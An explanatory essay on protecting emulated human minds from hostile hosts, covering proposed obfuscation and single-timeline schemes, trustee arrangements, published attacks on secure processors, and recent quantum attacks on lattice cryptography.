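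Mathematicians proved in 2001 that no general method of obfuscation can hide everything about a program except its outputs. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum later showed that indistinguishability obfuscation hides as much as any efficient method can. Their result doesn't specify how much that would be for a mind.

A host might also try trillions of malicious messages until one exploits a bug in the home, or persuade the occupant to hand over its own code. Christiano suggests that occupants might give up the ability to inspect their code to prevent such persuasion from working. The design also assumes that nobody kept an unprotected copy. The clinic that scanned the brain had one and cannot prove that it deleted the file. It could run that copy in an imitation home, and the copy could not tell that the home was fake.

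### What a secure home would cost

Christiano guessed that obfuscating an entire person would slow them down by a factor of around ten billion, so one second of thought would take 317 years. The proposed shortcut is to obfuscate only the controller and run the rest of the brain under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Christiano expected the slowdown from this approach to eventually be a factor of 100 to 1,000.

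Alternatively, the controller could check a proof that somebody else did the calculation correctly, which could take 2 to 100 times as much computation as the calculation alone. Methods designed for brains might do better than general ones, because a host already knows that it is running a brain and only needs to be kept from learning what is in it. Christiano would not have been surprised by an overall slowdown of a factor of 2, but also thought 10 or 10,000 plausible. At 10,000, an emulation that would otherwise think a thousand times faster than a person would think at a tenth of a person's speed.

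Even the small controller is far out of reach at present. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, calls the running time of the best-founded methods "literally galactic" in his guide *Obfuscation* (2026). It grows roughly as λ^10 or faster, where λ measures how hard the scrambling is to break. At a normal setting of λ = 100, λ^10 alone is 10^20.

Researchers have been quickly reducing the computing time that obfuscation needs. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced a slow step with simple matrix multiplication, which they estimated makes that step at least 2^118 (more than 10^35) times faster. They still describe obfuscation as far from practical because the other steps take so long. *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) calls the new running time "planetary" and suggests that a few more improvements might make some uses feasible. The faster methods rely on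 newer mathematical assumptions that cryptographers have tested less.

A third method, local mixing, avoids such assumptions by adding junk to a circuit and repeatedly swapping small groups of logic gates for different but equivalent ones. In *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026), Buterin calls it a "wild and risky bet" because earlier attempts of this kind kept failing.

### One timeline

Obfuscation does not stop anyone from copying the scrambled program, so the host could still rewind the mind after each refusal. Christiano's second proposal is meant to prevent this.

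One technical protection uses a small tamper-resistant device that contains a signing key and a counter. Before the host sends the mind an input, the device signs that input together with the counter's next number. The controller accepts the input only if the signature is valid and the number is next in the sequence.

Suppose the mind has received 5,000 inputs and the host asks it to serve for ten years. The device signs this question as number 5,001, and the mind refuses. The host restores the state from before the question and asks for nine years instead, but the device signs the new question as number 5,002. The restored mind expects number 5,001, so it does not run. If the host resends the original question with its original signature, it will get the same refusal. The mind can authorize a second copy of itself by accepting another device's public key.

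A person or company that the mind trusts could do the device's job, but every new input would require a message to them and a reply. If that exchange took a tenth of a second, a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience each wait as 100 seconds.

Christiano also describes a version that needs only very simple devices. Each device contains two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. For every input, the host names 100 unused devices for the next step, and the controller hashes the input and that list into a string of 100 zeros and ones. The string determines which secret the host must extract from each of the 100 devices already assigned to the current step. A different input would give a different string, so the host would need a different set of secrets to process it. If the first string has a 0 in the 37th place and the second has a 1, the host would need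 both secrets from the 37th device, but it can get only one.

Using 100 devices per input is too few if the host knows the hash function, because the host could search in advance for two inputs that produce the same string. That search would take roughly 2^50 attempts, about a quadrillion, which ordinary computers can manage, so 256 devices per input would be much safer. Even at 100 devices per input, a mind receiving one input a second would use more than three billion devices a year, so it would have to receive its inputs in large batches.

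The most ambitious version needs no trusted device. A small quantum computer holds 100 pairs of secrets in superposition, a state that includes both members of each pair at once. It can prove that it has both, but measuring either one destroys the other. Before each step, the controller makes the quantum computer change the secrets irreversibly and prove the change, which prevents the host from going back and taking a different step. To authorize a copy, the mind has the computer expand the 100 pairs to 400, uses up 200 in a check, and gives 100 to each copy.

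Christiano gave this at least an 85% chance of working but admitted that it needed new ideas. It would not stop a host from saving a copy beforehand and using it to start the procedure many times, and it would fail against anyone whose quantum computer could run the entire home in superposition. Cryptographers have since worked on one-shot signatures, which would suit this purpose. They are made with a quantum key that can sign only one message. The version in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme* (2025) also depends on obfuscation, so it would need the same breakthrough as the home.

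One of Christiano's readers pointed out a way around all these versions. A host could train an AI model on everything the mind has said, try thousands of arguments on the model, and use only the best one on the mind, which would hear the question only once. The mind could make the model less accurate by speaking less, but it would then have fewer friends.

### What the host can still do

A host that can't read, edit or rewind a mind can still delete it, pause it forever or cut off its messages. One reader compared an encrypted home without messages to solitary confinement. The occupant could invite company in, but a guest with their own encrypted home would run inside two layers of encryption. If each layer slowed the guest by a factor of 100, the guest would run 10,000 times slower. Christiano replied that friends would talk from separate homes. If each friend keeps a private key at home,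 a host that controls the connection can cut it but can't impersonate either of them.

Christiano replied more broadly that a host with nothing to gain from a protected mind would not bother to run it, and that not being run is better than being tortured. This protection works against someone who wants to fill a data center with unpaid workers, but not against someone who wants a ransom, because a family will pay for a mind even if the kidnapper can't use it. Secure homes would prevent pre-restoration editing and repeated asking, but would do almost nothing to prevent conditional restoration.

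### Backups that nobody can run

The single-timeline rule can even strengthen a custodian's position. Under the rule, a copy accepts a new input only with a signature from the counting device. If that device is in the salvage dealer's office, a rival with an equally good copy has nothing to offer, and the dealer can ask for 99 years again.

Ordinary backups have a similar problem. A backup from January can't accept a new input in December, because its count is too low. It first has to receive every input since January, in the original order and with the original signatures. At 10 megabits a second, roughly the rate of good video, a year of inputs would take up only about 39 terabytes, compared with at least 1,000 for the emulation itself. But a hostile host won't share them, and catching up would mean putting the mind through the whole year again, including anything terrible that happened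 in it.

The conflict is hard to avoid because the controller can't distinguish a rescue from an abuse. In both cases, somebody starts an old state and gives it different inputs. The reader who raised the problem suggested that the controller could make an exception and accept a backup if a group of trusted parties attested that the original was lost. The person would still lose everything since the last save, which might be a week or ten years.

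Those parties would struggle to confirm that the original was gone. The word "lost" also needs a broad definition. If it covers only destruction, a custodian demanding money can block the exception by showing that it still has the mind. Refusing to run the mind on the agreed terms for, say, six months should count as losing it.

Trustees could then limit the danger of two copies running at once by issuing permits. Each permit would let the mind receive a million more inputs before it had to stop and wait for another. Counting days instead wouldn't work, because the host controls any clock the mind can see. If a custodian refused to release the mind, the trustees would stop issuing permits to its copy and authorize a backup elsewhere. The custodian's copy would stop when its last permit ran out. This lets the trustees stop a mind that is running happily, so several of them should have to agree,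 as with split keys.

The same reader imagined an outside agency that would regularly check that hosts were running everyone in their care and had an up-to-date state of each person, and would punish hosts that failed either check. This would protect against conditional restoration better than any of the cryptography, but only where the agency had authority over the host.

People who fear being enslaved more than never waking up may still prefer the strict rule, with no exceptions. They should at least have someone other than the custodian keep the counting device.

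### An earlier self with a veto

Bostrom and Shulman suggested letting an earlier saved state of a mind veto edits. This may suit people better than a ban on all edits, because some edits are legitimate. If the custodian proposed removing a phobia, for example, a trustee would run the earlier state, explain the proposal to it, and perhaps let it talk to a trial copy without the phobia.

An earlier self's veto does not by itself prevent or reveal editing. A custodian can skip the review, lie to the earlier self, or keep restarting it until it approves. The veto becomes useful when combined with other measures. If the holders of a split key release the record for editing only after the earlier self has signed its approval, they can prevent an unreviewed edit. If they know the hash of the version it approved, they can detect a different one.

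The single-timeline rule would forbid the review, because the reviewer is an old state. Before she is stored, the woman could avoid this by authorizing a second copy of herself that has its own counting device and stays switched off until somebody proposes an edit. The rule would then strengthen the veto, because the custodian couldn't rewind the reviewer after a refusal and ask again.

The reviewer should judge only what a custodian or repairer wants to change, not what the person has learned from living. Someone who saved a state at 25 and has since forgiven her father, or lost her faith, doesn't need her younger self's permission. The reviewer is also a person, woken for an afternoon to answer a question about someone else's life, and she may not want to be switched off afterward. The woman who creates the reviewer should settle beforehand what will happen to her, although the reviewer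 may come to disagree.

### Secure processors and the people who own them

Attestation is much closer to everyday use than obfuscation is. Server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a protected program's memory and sign a statement identifying the program they started. If a trustworthy processor ran the mind, it could sign the hash of the record it had loaded, and the woman's brother could check that hash from home.

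Two attacks published in autumn 2025 make this much less reassuring. For the first, Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built a circuit board for about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory. The board behaves normally while the machine starts up and passes the checks, then secretly redirects some memory addresses. This lets an attacker tamper with protected data or put back old encrypted contents, which could rewind a mind held in that memory.

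In the second, TEE.fail, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix used under $1,000 of equipment to spy on newer memory. They recovered keys that Intel and AMD systems use to sign attestations, and could also undermine the attestations of Nvidia's AI chips. A custodian with such keys could sign a statement that the unedited woman is running in a protected processor while running an edited version elsewhere.

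Both attacks require physical access to the machine. Intel and AMD don't design these products to withstand such attacks, which is reasonable when the customer is a business renting servers from a provider it mostly trusts. But a custodian owns the machine and may have unsupervised access to it for decades. Attestation can reveal an edit to outsiders if someone honest controls the hardware, but it may neither prevent nor reveal the edit if the custodian does.

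Christiano's counting device might resist these attacks better, because the attacks exploited memory outside the processor, and a device that stores only a key and a number can keep both inside one chip. Keeping the device with a trustee in another building would be safer still. A reader suggested a chip that blows a fuse after the mind is loaded, permanently disabling outside changes to the mind. That would prevent editing on that chip, but a custodian who could still read the mind could copy it to an ordinary computer and edit it there.

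### Encryption that has to last for centuries

A thief who copies an encrypted mind can wait 200 years for someone to break the encryption, and replacing the encryption on the family's copy would leave the stolen copy unchanged.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the regular pattern in structured lattices. Lattices are the grids of points behind most encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Designers often use structured ones because the pattern makes encryption faster, and they assume attackers can't exploit it. For a fixed number of components, each of size *n*, the algorithm's running time grows like *n*^(log *n*). Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2^64 to 2^81, compared with a rise from 2^256 to 2^512 if the work grew like 2^*n*.

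The attack does not break any encryption in use. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that deployed systems use components of size 256, 512 or 1,024, far smaller than the sizes at which the attack becomes worthwhile. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers briefed by Anthropic estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of two US standards. The work required for the attack also rises steeply with the number of components, and the more secure versions of those standards use more components.

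For a stored mind, the direction of progress matters more than today's safety margin. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said that its "long-term confidence" in two major standards had fallen. Four months earlier, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most common cipher for stored data. Neither attack affected systems in use.

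Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers some of the other results evidence for their security. Aaronson expects designers to fall back on them despite their larger keys. A family storing a mind for centuries should accept a larger key, since even one of several megabytes is tiny beside a petabyte-sized mind.

Secure homes are more exposed than encrypted files. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) notes that the obfuscation method with the best-founded assumptions is not secure against quantum computers. A home that used a quantum computer to enforce its timeline would therefore need a different method, and the leading alternatives use lattices. Diamond iO depends on two newer assumptions and on a standard lattice problem that need not involve structured lattices. The November attack doesn't break it, but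 AI systems have only begun to look for weaknesses in assumptions like these.

CIRG recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that people can replace a broken method quickly. A family can follow the first recommendation by encrypting the record twice, with two unrelated ciphers and separately split keys, so that a thief would have to break both. The second recommendation is difficult to follow for a secure home. A mind in storage can't move itself to a better-protected home, as an awake occupant could, and any trustees with the power to move it can also read and edit it.
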